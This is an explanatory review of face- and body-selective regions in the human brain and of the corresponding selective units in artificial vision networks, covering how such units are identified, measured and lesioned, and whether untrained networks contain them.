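# Face- and body-selective units in vision networks and what happens when they are removed

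## What brain damage shows about recognising faces and bodies

People recognise things by sight using cortex that runs along the side and underside of the brain, from the occipital lobe at the back into the temporal lobe. Patches of this cortex respond much more to one category, such as faces, bodies, scenes or written words, than to others. Damage there can leave a person unable to recognise one category but still able to recognise much else. The best-known example is prosopagnosia, a severe difficulty in recognising faces, which the German neurologist Joachim Bodamer described in 1947. It can follow a stroke, an injury or surgery, and some people have it from early life.

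Artificial neural networks that learn to recognise images also contain units that respond mainly to faces or mainly to bodies. Researchers can switch these units off and measure what the network no longer recognises, which nobody can do as cleanly in a person. Comparing networks with people is only useful if the human evidence is sound, and that evidence is more mixed than we would expect if the brain had neatly separate areas for faces and bodies.

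Recognising faces can refer to three abilities that are easy to confuse. Noticing a face means registering that one is somewhere in view. Telling faces from other things means sorting a picture as a face rather than a cup or a car. Face identification means knowing whose face it is, and this is the ability that people with prosopagnosia lack. Typically, they can see that a face is in front of them but cannot tell that it belongs to their sister.

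### The fusiform face area and the extrastriate body area

The face region got its name from an experiment with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures local changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The fusiform face area*, scanned 15 people while they looked at faces and assorted common objects. In 12 of them, a patch of the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the temporal lobe, was significantly more active for faces than for objects.

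That contrast alone proves little, because faces differ from common objects in many ways. So Kanwisher and colleagues first located the patch in each person and then ran new comparisons within it. In five people, the patch responded more to intact two-tone faces than to scrambled ones, and more to photographs of faces than to photographs of houses. In another five, it responded more to faces with the hair hidden than to human hands, even when participants had to match successive pictures instead of just looking. Like the faces, the houses all belonged to a single category, and hands are both animate and human, so the results count against the idea that the patch handles fine distinctions in general or responds to anything alive. The matching task makes it harder to argue that people had just paid more attention to the faces. The patch is now called the fusiform face area, or FFA. Researchers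 call a fixed set of images used to find such a region in each individual a functional localizer, and they now use the same method on networks.

Paul Downing, Yuhong Jiang, Miles Shuman and Nancy Kanwisher added a region for bodies in 2001, the extrastriate body area, or EBA. It lies on the side of the brain, just inside the skull from a point behind the ears. According to MIT News, it responded strongly to body parts such as hands, feet and elbows, and to whole people in photographs, silhouettes and even stick figures. It responded much less to stick figures whose parts the researchers had rearranged so that they no longer made a human shape. Mammals drew a moderate response, and a human face drew no more than an inanimate object did. (Later mapping has complicated the outline: *From localization to distribution* found a body-selective patch in the right parietal lobe as well as the expected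 ones on both sides of the brain.)

A brain region can only be called selective relative to whatever else the participants saw, and the early studies compared only a handful of categories. Downing, Chan and colleagues (2006), in *Domain specificity in visual cortex*, therefore showed 12 people scenes and 19 categories of object. The FFA still responded most strongly to faces and the EBA to bodies.

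This evidence shows only what a region responds to, and a region could respond to faces every time yet contribute nothing to recognising them. Pitcher, Walsh and Duchaine point out in *Transcranial magnetic stimulation studies of face processing* that imaging cannot show that a region is necessary for an ability. Showing that requires something to interfere with the region.

### Why a double dissociation is stronger than a single one

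A single dissociation, in which brain damage impairs task A but spares task B, does not show that the brain has a separate system for A, because A may simply be harder. Suppose a patient can no longer identify faces but can still name objects. Damage to a single all-purpose recognition system could produce this pattern. If telling faces apart takes 80 per cent of the system's capacity and telling a chair from a table takes 50, damage that leaves 60 per cent will abolish the first ability and spare the second.

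If a single system recognised both faces and objects, and faces were harder, damage to it could not leave a person able to recognise faces but not chairs. Neurologists have met such patients, as well as patients with the opposite problem. Together the two kinds of patient make a double dissociation, which a difference in difficulty cannot explain. Moscovitch, Winocur and Behrmann (1997), in *What is special about face recognition?*, point out that the argument works in either direction. Some psychologists have held that faces are harder than objects because they are so alike, and others that faces are easier because people practise on them all their lives. Either view can account for only one of the two kinds of patient.

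The neurologist Antonio Damasio and colleagues proposed that prosopagnosia is a loss of the ability to tell members of any one category apart. An ordinary object test would miss this problem, because naming a chair as a chair doesn't require that ability, whereas recognising whose face it is does. Some of their patients did have trouble within other categories too. But Moscovitch and colleagues list people with severe prosopagnosia who could still tell apart individual pairs of glasses, cars or sheep, and other people who struggled with glasses or cows but had no trouble with faces. These cases are few, but they test the proposal directly because they compare equally fine distinctions.

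Moscovitch and colleagues made the most thorough study of the reverse pattern, in a man they call CK. He was hit in a motor-vehicle accident while jogging in January 1988, at about 26, and came out of the coma with object agnosia (an inability to recognise objects by sight) and severe difficulty in reading. His visual acuity was normal, and he could laboriously copy a drawing part by part without knowing what it showed. He mistook a pen in a marble stand for a trophy until he touched it. He had collected thousands of toy soldiers but could no longer tell a Roman from a Greek by sight. Aircraft had once been a passion of his, but he scored at chance on a formal test of them.

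CK's scores on tests of face recognition, however, were well above the cutoff for impairment. The experimenters set this cutoff at two standard deviations below the average of control groups of a dozen or more people.

| Test | Controls, mean (standard deviation) | CK |
|---|---|---|
| Famous faces, set A | 54 (12) | 66 |
| Famous faces, set B | 54 (13) | 53 |
| Famous people at unfamiliar ages, out of 50 | 30 (10) | 32 |
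| Picking the "parents" of a computer-blended face | 79 (8) | 78 |
| Matching strangers across views and lighting, out of 54 | 45.6 | 49 |
| Remembering 16 new faces, at once | 13.2 (1.5), young adults | 12.3 |
| Remembering them after 20 minutes | 11.1 (1.6), young adults | 11.7 |

These tests require identifying faces and making fine discriminations between them, which was supposed to be hard. But when the experimenters turned faces upside down, or cut them up and separated the pieces, CK's performance dropped far more than the controls' did. When they showed him faces composed of objects, he saw the face and was rarely aware of the objects. Moscovitch and colleagues concluded that people normally have two systems for recognising faces, and that CK had kept the one that takes in an upright face as a whole but lost the one that works from parts, which other people rely on when a face is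 inverted or broken up.

CK's case shows that one of the two abilities can be lost while the other is spared, but it doesn't show where in the brain either is located, because scans revealed no damage beyond a hint of thinning where the occipital and temporal lobes meet. It also doesn't show whether the spared system handles only faces or anything the brain perceives as a whole, with faces as the most common example.

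The only evidence about how CK perceived bodies is an anecdote. He would sometimes see a foot sticking out from under a cover and mistake it for an inanimate object. Nobody tested this formally, but if it reflects a real deficit, his spared face system did not extend to the rest of the body. A group study of patients by Moro and colleagues (2008) provides better evidence that brain damage can impair the perception of bodies. It implicated the part of the right fusiform gyrus where a second body-selective patch usually lies.

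### Disrupting healthy brains

Evidence from patients is hard to interpret because nobody measured their abilities before the injury, their lesions follow blood vessels and skull fractures instead of the borders of functional regions, and their brains have had months or years to adapt. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) avoids much of this. A brief, very strong current in a coil on the scalp produces a magnetic field that passes through the skull and induces a current in the cortex below. This makes neurons there fire or shift their resting state at the wrong moment, disrupting the region for a fraction of a second. Researchers call this effect a virtual lesion. Each volunteer can do the same task with and without stimulation.

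In 2009 Pitcher and colleagues used TMS to separate the processing of faces, bodies and objects. They first scanned each volunteer with a functional localizer and found three neighbouring regions on the outer surface of the right hemisphere: the EBA, the object-selective lateral occipital area, and the occipital face area. Like the FFA, the occipital face area responds selectively to faces, but it lies further back and probably handles an earlier stage of the analysis. The volunteers then saw a computer-generated face, body or object, followed by a second picture from the same category, and had to say whether the two were the same. The experimenters had made the pictures by blending two originals in varying proportions, so some pairs were much harder to judge than others. As the second picture appeared, the coil delivered ten pulses per second for half a second.

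Magnetic stimulation of the occipital face area impaired judgements of faces but not of bodies or objects. Stimulating the extrastriate body area (EBA) impaired only judgements of bodies, and stimulating the lateral occipital area impaired only judgements of objects. Task difficulty cannot explain this pattern, because each task was impaired at a different site. General discomfort from the coil cannot explain it either, because each site served as a control for the other two. These results are better evidence than any single patient provides that recognising faces and bodies depends on partly separate tissue.

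TMS provides no direct evidence about the FFA, which is probably too deep for it to reach. Its effect seems to disappear somewhere between two and three centimetres below the surface of the cortex. Surgeons can reach the FFA, however. In *Face recognition in human extrastriate cortex*, Allison, Ginter and colleagues recorded from electrodes on the surface of the visual cortex in 24 patients. Small areas of the fusiform gyrus and the neighbouring inferior temporal gyrus gave a characteristic electrical response to faces, and none to scrambled faces, cars or butterflies. When the team passed current through the same places, the patients were often briefly unable to name familiar faces. This symptom is slightly ambiguous, since a person can recognise a face without recalling the name, but the experimenters had already singled out these sites by their response to faces.

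The occipital face area and the FFA also seem to serve different abilities. Pitcher and colleagues describe an fMRI experiment that used faces blended between Margaret Thatcher and Marilyn Monroe. Activity in the occipital face area changed whenever the picture changed, while activity in the FFA changed only when the face stopped looking like one woman and started looking like the other, as one would expect of a region concerned with identity. Yet damage around the occipital face area can cause severe prosopagnosia even in people whose right FFA is intact, so a working FFA is not enough to recognise whose face it is. *Beyond simple dissociations and functional selectivity* argues from such cases that people can still tell faces from objects without an occipital face area, perhaps because other visual areas connect directly to the FFA, but that judging identity appears to need the whole network.

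### Patients who do not fit

Most patients in this literature sought help because something went wrong with their vision. A person who lost a face or body region and noticed nothing would never come to a laboratory. Susilo, Yang and colleagues, in *Normal Body Perception despite the Loss of Right Fusiform Gyrus*, raise this problem and describe a patient who illustrates it, a physician they call Galen. In 2004 surgeons removed a tangle of abnormal blood vessels from his right temporal lobe, along with most of the right fusiform gyrus. Afterwards he had trouble recognising faces, and testing confirmed prosopagnosia.

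The second body region mentioned above, the fusiform body area, is normally also in the fusiform gyrus. All five control participants had one on the right, but Galen had none, even when the researchers relaxed the threshold for finding it. He still passed all eight tests of body perception they gave him. He had to spot a body among 25 small pictures, compare the shapes of headless bodies, judge which of two bodies was more masculine, detect changes of posture (in one test with headless bodies, in another with bodies that had a head but no face), match a woman's body across two photographs, read emotion from posture, and learn six bodies and pick them out later.

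How much weight "passed" can bear depends on the statistics. For a single patient with score x, and n controls with mean m and standard deviation s, the test computes

t = (x − m) / (s √((n + 1)/n))

and calls the patient impaired if t falls below a cutoff, here about −1.73. With 20 controls that means scoring nearly 1.8 standard deviations below average. Galen's lowest result, on the spotting task, was −1.36. So the tests exclude a severe deficit in body perception, of the sort he had with faces, and could have missed a mild one.

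Galen also kept more of his body system than of his face system. He still had an EBA on both sides and a fusiform body area on the left, although all three were smaller than the controls' average. His right EBA, for example, measured 1,188 cubic millimetres, against 2,916 for the controls. He lacked a normal response in both the right FFA and the right occipital face area. Nobody had scanned him before the operation, so he may never have had a right fusiform body area, or he may have lost it and recovered in the years before the tests. Susilo and colleagues acknowledge all of this. They seem right to conclude only that a person can perceive bodies normally without a right fusiform body area, which does not mean that the region does nothing in people who have it.

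In *Functional outcomes following lesions in visual cortex*, Liu and Behrmann reviewed published reports of 46 patients who had lost part of the visual cortex early in life. Damage to the relevant part of the cortex typically affected more than one of the three categories they examined (faces, objects and words), and most of the children improved only a little over time. These results fit neither of two extreme views. If each region had one function fixed in advance, a child who lost the face region would never recover face recognition but would keep everything else. If any part of the cortex could take over from any other, the child would recover completely.

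Adam's case, the one most often cited as evidence for an innate face region, shows how hard these reports are to interpret. He had meningitis on the first day of his life, which damaged both sides of his brain. At 16 he could not identify a single face from his favourite television programme, but he could name 75 per cent of non-living things and 40 per cent of living ones. Martha Farah and her colleagues concluded that the genome sets aside tissue for faces, since no other tissue had learned to recognise them in 16 years. Liu and Behrmann object that the tests were not equally difficult, because the face test required him to identify individuals and the object test only kinds. They add that Adam had poor acuity and gaps in his visual field, so his cortex may never have received images good enough to learn from. By contrast, six other children had damage to only one hemisphere, before birth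 or in their first year. Five of them later recognised famous faces, although three of the six had trouble sorting photographs of faces into matching pairs.

The loss of several categories at once is weaker evidence against specialised regions than it might seem, because face, object and word regions lie within a few centimetres of each other, and a lesion that a neurologist would consider small can cover several of them. The finding is evidence against the simplest picture of development, in which each region matures and fails on its own. The review did not include bodies among its categories.

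People with developmental prosopagnosia, who have had the condition from early life without any injury, provide similar evidence. *Congenital prosopagnosia without object agnosia?* (Geskin and Behrmann, 2017) addresses whether their problem is limited to faces, which is part of a long-running dispute over whether people recognise different classes of things with one system or several. Jiahui, Yang and Duchaine (2018), in *Developmental prosopagnosics have widespread selectivity reductions across category-selective visual cortex*, scanned 22 such people and found that the difference between the response to faces and the response to objects was smaller than normal in all 12 face regions, significantly so in five. Four of the six scene regions were also less selective than normal, and two of the four body regions showed a marginal reduction. These are correlations, and weak selectivity could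 be a result of poor face recognition as easily as its cause. Still, the findings make it harder to treat developmental prosopagnosia as a fault in the face system alone.

The evidence from adults supports the claim that some brain tissue matters much more for faces than for bodies or objects, and that other tissue matters much more for bodies. It does not support inferring from an fMRI map alone that a region is necessary. In one operation, surgeons removed a face region and probably a body region from Galen's right fusiform gyrus. He could no longer identify faces but still perceived bodies as well as anyone, presumably because the remaining tissue was sufficient. Researchers therefore need to measure separately how strongly a region responds to its category and how much losing it impairs a person.

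### Layers, filters, units and lesions in a network

Both are easy to measure in an artificial vision network, which is a long series of arithmetic steps called layers. An image enters as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the amounts of red, green and blue. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before and passes on the results.

In a convolutional network, the kind that most of this research uses, the main layers do their combining with filters. A filter is a small block of numbers called weights, which works as a pattern detector. The network lays it over every position of the image, or of the previous layer's output, multiplies each weight by the number underneath, adds up the products together with a constant b, and in most designs replaces a negative total with zero:

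a = max(0, b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

A filter's output is large where the input resembles its pattern and small or zero elsewhere. A unit is one filter at one position, and a is its output for a given image. A layer with 512 filters, each applied at 14 × 14 positions, has 100,352 units, but the 196 units that belong to one filter share the same weights and respond to the same pattern in different places. Filters in early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, and those in later layers to more complicated patterns. The last few layers often have no filters. Each unit there has its own weights and takes input from the whole previous layer, so it has no position in the image.

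The network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them to improve the network's score on a formula called the training objective. For a network that classifies images, the usual formula is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. Its value is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. After each batch of images, training changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers this value. The formula contains nothing about faces, so the network has to learn to tell people apart if the labels are their names, but not if they all share the label "person".

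To lesion a network, a researcher sets the output of chosen units to zero, leaves the rest unchanged and runs the test images again. Silencing a single unit removes the response to a pattern at one place in the image, while silencing a whole filter removes it everywhere, which is closer to losing a brain region. In other ways the procedure is more like magnetic stimulation than a stroke, because the same network serves as its own control, the damage disappears when the researcher restores the units, and the network has no time to adapt unless training resumes. Lesioning a network also avoids patient selection, since a researcher can test a thousand different lesions, including random ones of the same size, and report the results, including any that did no harm.

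Setting a unit's output to zero may make a network fail even if the unit carried no information about the task. If the unit normally puts out a large number for almost every image, the later layers were never trained to handle a constant zero. Some researchers use the unit's average output instead for this reason. Task difficulty can also mislead. If a network identifies faces badly after a lesion but still sorts objects well, faces may simply have been the harder task for it. Neurologists check for this by looking for another lesion that impairs object recognition but spares face recognition, and the same check can be used on networks.

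## How selective units are found in a network

Researchers have to identify the face-selective units in a network before they can silence them. They use a functional localizer, often with the same pictures as in brain imaging. The procedure involves several choices, and different choices can pick out quite different units.

### The localizer procedure

The most widely used set of pictures is fLoc, which Anthony Stigliani, Kevin Weiner and Kalanit Grill-Spector published in 2015 for brain scanning. *A Probabilistic Functional Atlas of Human Occipito-Temporal Visual Cortex* describes its five main categories as faces (adults and children), bodies (including separate limbs), scenes (houses and corridors), objects (cars and musical instruments) and characters (numbers and made-up words). The pictures are greyscale, with simple visual properties matched across categories so that a unit isn't counted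 as face-selective just because the faces were brighter. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) used 288 pictures from each category and 144 scrambled ones.

Researchers feed each picture to the network once and record the output of every unit in a layer. Once is enough because these networks have no noise, so a unit always gives the same output for the same picture. A unit's responses to faces vary only because the faces differ.

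Prince and colleagues compared each unit's responses to faces with its responses to bodies, scenes, objects, characters and scrambled pictures, one category at a time. A unit counted as face-selective only if it responded more strongly to faces in all five comparisons. If they had pooled the other categories, a unit that responded almost as strongly to bodies as to faces could have passed because it barely responded to anything else.

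A layer can have tens of thousands of units, so some will pass a selectivity test by luck. The fifth layer of AlexNet, an influential eight-layer network from 2012, has 43,264. If none had a real preference, a single comparison at the usual 5 per cent level would still flag about 2,160, half of them for faces. Prince and colleagues therefore controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged units. The standard method sorts the p-values of all m units from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth value is no more than 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the first k units. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026) instead uses a fixed probability cut-off of about 7 in a trillion, which is so strict that luck hardly matters. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*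 (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) uses a cut-off of 0.001 without correcting for the number of units tested. This cut-off is looser, but few units would respond more to faces than to five other categories by luck alone.

None of this prevents errors caused by peculiarities of the pictures. If the faces in a set are round and the objects have straight edges, a unit that responds to curves will look face-selective however many pictures are used. Raman and Hosoya (2020), in *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing*, raise this concern about early layers, where simple pattern detectors may meet the usual criterion because of some regularity in face photographs, such as prominent eyes.

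The last step is therefore to test the chosen units on new pictures. Prince and colleagues used colour photographs with a wider range of objects. Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, included this test in their definition of face-selective units. In eight networks, they first picked candidate units that responded more to faces than to objects or scenes. They then required the candidates' average response to faces to exceed the response to every other category in two further sets of pictures, one of them fLoc. Only candidates in the final stage of the networks passed, and they made up 3.6 per cent of the units there. The failure of candidates from earlier stages suggests that Raman and Hosoya's concern was justified.

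Units differ in the scale of their outputs, so a few units with large outputs could dominate an average. Janini and Cichy therefore standardized each unit's outputs before averaging, by subtracting the unit's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The check on new pictures applies to the group's average, so some units in a group that passes may not prefer faces in those pictures.

### Measures of preference

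Researchers have several ways to put a number on a preference. Let F be a unit's average response to faces and N its average response to everything else. The face selectivity index, or FSI, is

FSI = (F − N) / (F + N)

The face-selectivity index (FSI) is 0 for a unit with no preference and 1 for a unit that responds only to faces. Since F/N = (1 + FSI)/(1 − FSI), where F and N are the responses to faces and non-faces, an index of 1/3 means that the unit responds twice as strongly to faces. Raman and Hosoya used 1/3 as their cut-off. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, used 0.3, which is a ratio of 1.86.

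The formula fails when a response falls below its baseline. With F = 3 and N = −1, it gives 2, above the intended maximum of 1. Raman and Hosoya, who measured responses relative to a blank image, set the index to 1 in such cases. *Color Tuning of Face-Selective Neurons in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* uses absolute values in the denominator, which also gives 1 in this example.

The FSI takes no account of how much a unit's responses vary from picture to picture. The measure d′ (d-prime) does, because it divides the difference by the spread:

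d′ = (F − N) / √((s_F² + s_N²)/2)

Here s_F and s_N are the standard deviations of the responses to faces and to everything else. Lado and Dobs required a d′ above 0.65, whereas *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, a study of brain cells, uses a cut-off of 0.2. Names also vary between papers. Baek and colleagues use the formula for d′ but call it a face-selectivity index (FSI), so a reader can't compare FSIs across papers without checking how each one defines the term.

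The pairwise t-test sets faces against one category at a time. If C is the average response to that category, s_C its standard deviation, and n_F and n_C the numbers of pictures, then

t = (F − C) / √(s_F²/n_F + s_C²/n_C)

A t-test can detect a very slight preference if there are enough pictures, because t equals the d′ for a pair of categories multiplied by √(n/2), where n is the number of pictures in each category. With 288 pictures per category, the multiplier is 12. Dipani and Ratan Murty required t to exceed 7 in every comparison, which corresponds to a d′ of at least 0.58. At the usual 5 per cent level, t has to reach only about 2, so a d′ of 0.16 is enough.

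Baek and colleagues used a rank-sum test, which ranks the responses by size and tests whether those to faces tend to rank higher. Because the test uses only the ranks, a few very large responses cannot determine the result.

The two-to-one rule requires F to be at least 2C for every other category separately. Any unit that passes also has an FSI of at least 1/3, but a unit with an FSI that high may not pass. Prince and colleagues tried the rule as an alternative to the t-test, in layers where the network has already replaced negative outputs with zero. It was slightly stricter than their t-test in some layers and more lenient in others, and the units selected by the two methods had very similar average responses to new pictures.

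### One unit under every measure

Suppose a unit responds as follows to 288 pictures in each of five categories. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out scrambled pictures to keep the arithmetic short.

| Category | Average response | Standard deviation | Response to faces divided by this one | t, faces against this category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 3.0 | 4.0 | | |
| Bodies | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
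| Objects | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.6 |
| Scenes | 0.6 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 9.1 |
| Characters | 0.4 | 1.0 | 7.5 | 10.7 |

The four non-face averages have a mean of 1.0, so the FSI is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5, which clearly passes. The standard deviation across all the non-face pictures is 2.21, so d′ is 2/√((16 + 4.88)/2) = 0.62, which just misses Lado and Dobs's cut-off. The next table gives the remaining results, along with the results for a localizer that contains no bodies.

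| Measure and cut-off | With bodies | Without bodies |
|---|---|---|
| FSI above 1/3 | 0.50, passes | 0.64, passes |
| d′ above 0.65 | 0.62, fails | 0.76, passes |
| Every t significant at 5 per cent, uncorrected | lowest t 3.4, passes | lowest t 7.6, passes |
| Every t above 7 | lowest t 3.4, fails | lowest t 7.6, passes |
| Two-to-one rule | lowest ratio 1.5, fails | lowest ratio 3.0, passes |

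The rank-sum test can't be calculated from averages because it needs the individual responses. With only 40 pictures per category, the t-value against bodies would fall to 1.3, and the unit would fail even the lenient t-test.

If the localizer contains no bodies, this unit passes every test in the table, although it responds to bodies two-thirds as strongly as to faces. Actual studies have left bodies out at this step. Raman and Hosoya compared faces only with non-face objects, and Janini and Cichy's procedure included bodies only at the checking stage. The choice of comparison categories probably matters more than the choice of formula for finding out whether a network handles faces and bodies separately.

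### Counting units and counting filters

A filter's units share the same weights, but Baek and colleagues found that their selectivity differs by position, presumably because each unit receives a different part of the picture. If most faces in the set are near the middle, a central unit receives eyes and noses while a unit in the corner receives background. Prince and colleagues therefore treated every position as a separate unit.

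To score a whole filter instead, researchers have to reduce its outputs at all positions to one number per picture, which can be the mean, the maximum, or the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared outputs). In a filter with 196 units, for example, six might rise from 1 to 10 when a face replaces another object, while the rest stay at 1. The mean would rise only from 1 to 1.28 (an FSI of 0.12), the L2 norm from 14 to 28.1 (0.34), and the maximum from 1 to 10 (0.82).

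If every filter in a layer behaved like this one, with 6 selective units out of 196, a researcher counting units would report that 3 per cent of the layer was face-selective, while one counting filters by their maximum response would report 100 per cent. Both figures would be correct, so a percentage means little unless readers know whether it refers to units or filters.

### How well the measures agree

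Lado and Dobs compared the measures directly in a dual-task VGG-16, a single network with 13 convolutional layers trained both to identify faces and to classify objects. They chose it because lesions had already shown that its face task depends on a distinct set of filters. They used the fLoc pictures to score units and filters in five of the layers by FSI, d′, the rank-sum test and the pairwise t-test with correction.

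Up to 20 per cent of the units in a layer were face-selective by the FSI, compared with at most 3 per cent by any other measure. For whole filters, d′ gave the highest figure, at up to 35 per cent. Taking the mean over positions gave fewer selective filters than taking the L2 norm or the maximum, as expected from the arithmetic above. Selectivity rose clearly towards the deeper layers only when measured by the FSI.

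Part of the gap between 20 and 3 per cent must come from the cut-offs Lado and Dobs chose, since an FSI of 0.3 need not be as strict as a d′ of 0.65. Another likely reason is that many single units do not respond to most pictures. A unit that averages 0.02 for faces and 0.01 for everything else has an FSI of 1/3, but if those averages come from a handful of pictures, the spread is large and d′ is small. Combining a filter's outputs over all positions should make its responses steadier, which would help to explain why so many more filters than units pass the d′ cut-off.

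Rankings don't depend on cut-offs, so they are a fairer test of agreement. Lado and Dobs ranked the filters of the last convolutional layer by each measure and compared the results with a ranking based on lesions. The FSI ranking came closest to the lesion ranking, with a rank correlation of −0.29. (The sign is presumably negative because the filter that matters most has rank 1, while the most selective filter has the highest FSI.) This is a weak relationship, in which the two rankings share about 8 per cent of their variance. The other three measures produced rankings similar to one another but different from both the FSI and lesion rankings. A later section covers whether preference predicts the effect of a lesion in other networks.

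Lado and Dobs also tested how much the chosen filters reveal about whose face is in a picture, which a localizer does not measure because it only compares faces with other things. For each measure, they took 96 filters, the largest number that every measure could supply, and trained a simple classifier to identify 100 people from the filters' outputs. The classifier learned from nine pictures of each person and was tested on the tenth. Accuracy was about the same for every measure.

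This result could mean that the choice of measure matters little, or that identity information is spread so widely through the layer that almost any 96 filters would do. Lado and Dobs do not report a comparison with randomly picked filters. The classifier's success also does not show that the network itself uses those filters to identify people. The weak correlation with lesions is more direct evidence on whether it does.

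From the seventh convolutional layer onwards, the measures agreed more in a trained network than in the same network before training, and agreement rose with depth only after training. Whether a unit counts as selective therefore depends more on the choice of measure if the unit is in an early layer or an untrained network. Lado and Dobs tested only faces and one type of network, and call for similar work on other categories and network designs.

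### What a preference for faces leaves open

Units that pass every comparison can still respond very differently from one another. Dipani and Ratan Murty point out that the usual definition covers both a unit that responds only to faces and one that responds to everything but slightly more to faces. Suppose a unit averages 1.2 for faces and 1.0 for each other category, with a standard deviation of 0.2 throughout. Its FSI is only 0.09, but with 288 pictures per category its t is 12 in every comparison, well above the strict cut-off of 7 that Dipani and Ratan Murty use. The unit passes because a t-test measures how reliable a preference is, and this small preference is very reliable.

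In *Deep Neural Networks Provide Insights into Distinct and Shared Selectivity for Faces*, van Dyck and Dobs (2025) used pairwise t-tests to sort units into face-selective, body-selective and mixed-selective groups, then showed the network new pictures. The groups kept their preferences on average, but the individual units lay along a continuum from faces to bodies. The boundaries between the groups therefore depend partly on the researcher's choices.

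Dipani and Ratan Murty also found that different localizers picked out very different units in the same network, which affects any comparison with the brain. They recommend using the same localizer on networks as on people, and repeating the analysis with another one to see whether the conclusion holds.

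## What training is needed for selective units to appear

Researchers who have applied localizers to untrained networks, whose weights are random numbers, disagree about whether any units prefer faces. They agree much more about trained networks, where selective units appear under several kinds of training, including some that use no labels and one that uses no faces.

### Face-selective units in random networks

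Baek and colleagues tested 100 untrained copies of AlexNet, with every weight drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. They recorded the networks' responses to 200 greyscale pictures from each of six categories: faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. A unit counted as face-selective if a rank-sum test showed a stronger response to faces than to each of the other five categories. On average, 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer (0.58 per cent) met this criterion. The first two layers had almost none (0.008 and 0.047 per cent), so the preference seems to need several layers of computation.

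The units responded no more to "texforms", which keep the texture of a face but lose its layout, than to other objects, and they preferred upright faces to inverted ones. This suggests that they were not simply responding to skin texture or to isolated eyes and noses. Their preference for faces also held for four new sets of faces, some in colour and some computer-generated. Selective units still appeared when the researchers varied the spread of the random weights from 5 to 200 per cent of the usual value.

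To see whether the units carried useful information, Baek and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell faces from other pictures using the units' outputs. In one network, the classifier did nearly as well with the 465 face-selective units as with the whole layer. But it also did well with units selective for other categories, since a weak response from a unit that prefers horns is a clue that the picture may be a face. The classifier only had to tell faces from other things, so the experiment did not test whether the units can be used to tell one face from another.

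The proposed mechanism combines layered random wiring with the simplicity of faces. The wiring leaves every unit favouring some arbitrary pattern. Face photographs share one basic layout, so a unit that responds strongly to one face will probably respond strongly to most of them. Chairs vary more, so a unit that responds to one chair may not respond to the next. Among 43,264 arbitrary patterns, a few hundred happen to suit the layout of a face.

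If this is right, any category whose pictures produce similar responses should have selective units too. Baek and colleagues measured this similarity with the silhouette index,

SI = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the distance of a category's pictures from their own centre, in the space of the layer's responses, and b is the distance between the centres of different categories. The index approaches 1 for a tight, well-separated cluster and falls to zero or below for a scattered one. When they tested the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, only 39 had selective units. The number of units correlated with the index at 0.59, and no category with an index below 0.036 had any.

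On this account, selectivity is not unique to faces. The network with 465 face-selective units also had 772 units that preferred horns, 107 that preferred flowers and 63 that preferred chairs. Only 7 preferred hands, the one body part in the set, so random wiring seems to produce far fewer body-selective units than face-selective ones.

### Whether these units count as selective

Prince and colleagues repeated the search in an untrained AlexNet and found selective units there too, but they were fewer and more weakly selective than after training. In fc6, the first layer after the convolutional ones, 14.6 per cent of units preferred faces, bodies, scenes or written characters, compared with 35.7 per cent in the trained network. These figures combine all four categories, so they are not comparable with the 0.58 per cent for faces alone. The mean t-value of the selective units was 6.6 without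 training and 13.4 with it, which corresponds to a d′ of roughly 0.55 and 1.1. The untrained network's preferences did not carry over to a separate set of colour pictures.

Dipani and Ratan Murty tested 20 untrained networks, made from five random starts of each of four designs. Three of the designs were convolutional and one was a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and computes how they relate to one another. None of the 20 met the criterion of t above 7 for faces, bodies and scenes, and several had no unit above that cut-off. At a cut-off of 3, selective units appeared, but their preferences did not consistently hold for new pictures. Every trained network they examined had selective units that passed both the cut-off and the check on new pictures.

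Part of this dispute is only about where to draw the line. The cut-offs become comparable once converted into the smallest d′ that a unit needs against any one category. (For the rank-sum test the conversion assumes that responses follow a bell curve.)

| Test | Pictures per category | Smallest d′ that passes | Result without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dipani and Ratan Murty, t above 3 | 288 | 0.25 | Selective units in all four designs |
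| Baek and colleagues, rank-sum test at 0.001 | 200 | about 0.34 | 0.58 per cent of the last convolutional layer, for faces |
| Dipani and Ratan Murty, t above 7 | 288 | 0.58 | No network qualified for all three categories |

A unit with a d′ of 0.4 counts as face-selective by one of these standards but not by another. Random networks seem to contain many such units, and no one in the dispute denies that they exist.

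The disagreement about new pictures is more serious, because a lower cut-off does not remove it. The four new sets that Baek and colleagues used contained only faces, so a unit could pass by responding weakly to hands, horns, flowers and chairs, even if it responded as strongly to a car or a corridor as to a face. The other two teams also replaced the non-face pictures, and the untrained units did badly on this harder test. Colour is unlikely to be the reason, since some of the new faces that Baek and colleagues' units preferred were also in colour. Running the harder test on those same units would show whether they prefer faces to objects in general or only to those four kinds. The second seems more likely, in which case most of them are not category-selective in the sense of reliably preferring faces to everything else tested.

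Random networks do have some structure, however. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, a 2026 comparison of 79 network designs, found that untrained networks share some dimensions of response with one another far more than chance would predict. It also found that untrained networks predict activity in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, where face cells are common, much worse than trained networks do, with an average correlation of 0.16 compared with 0.36 for trained networks.

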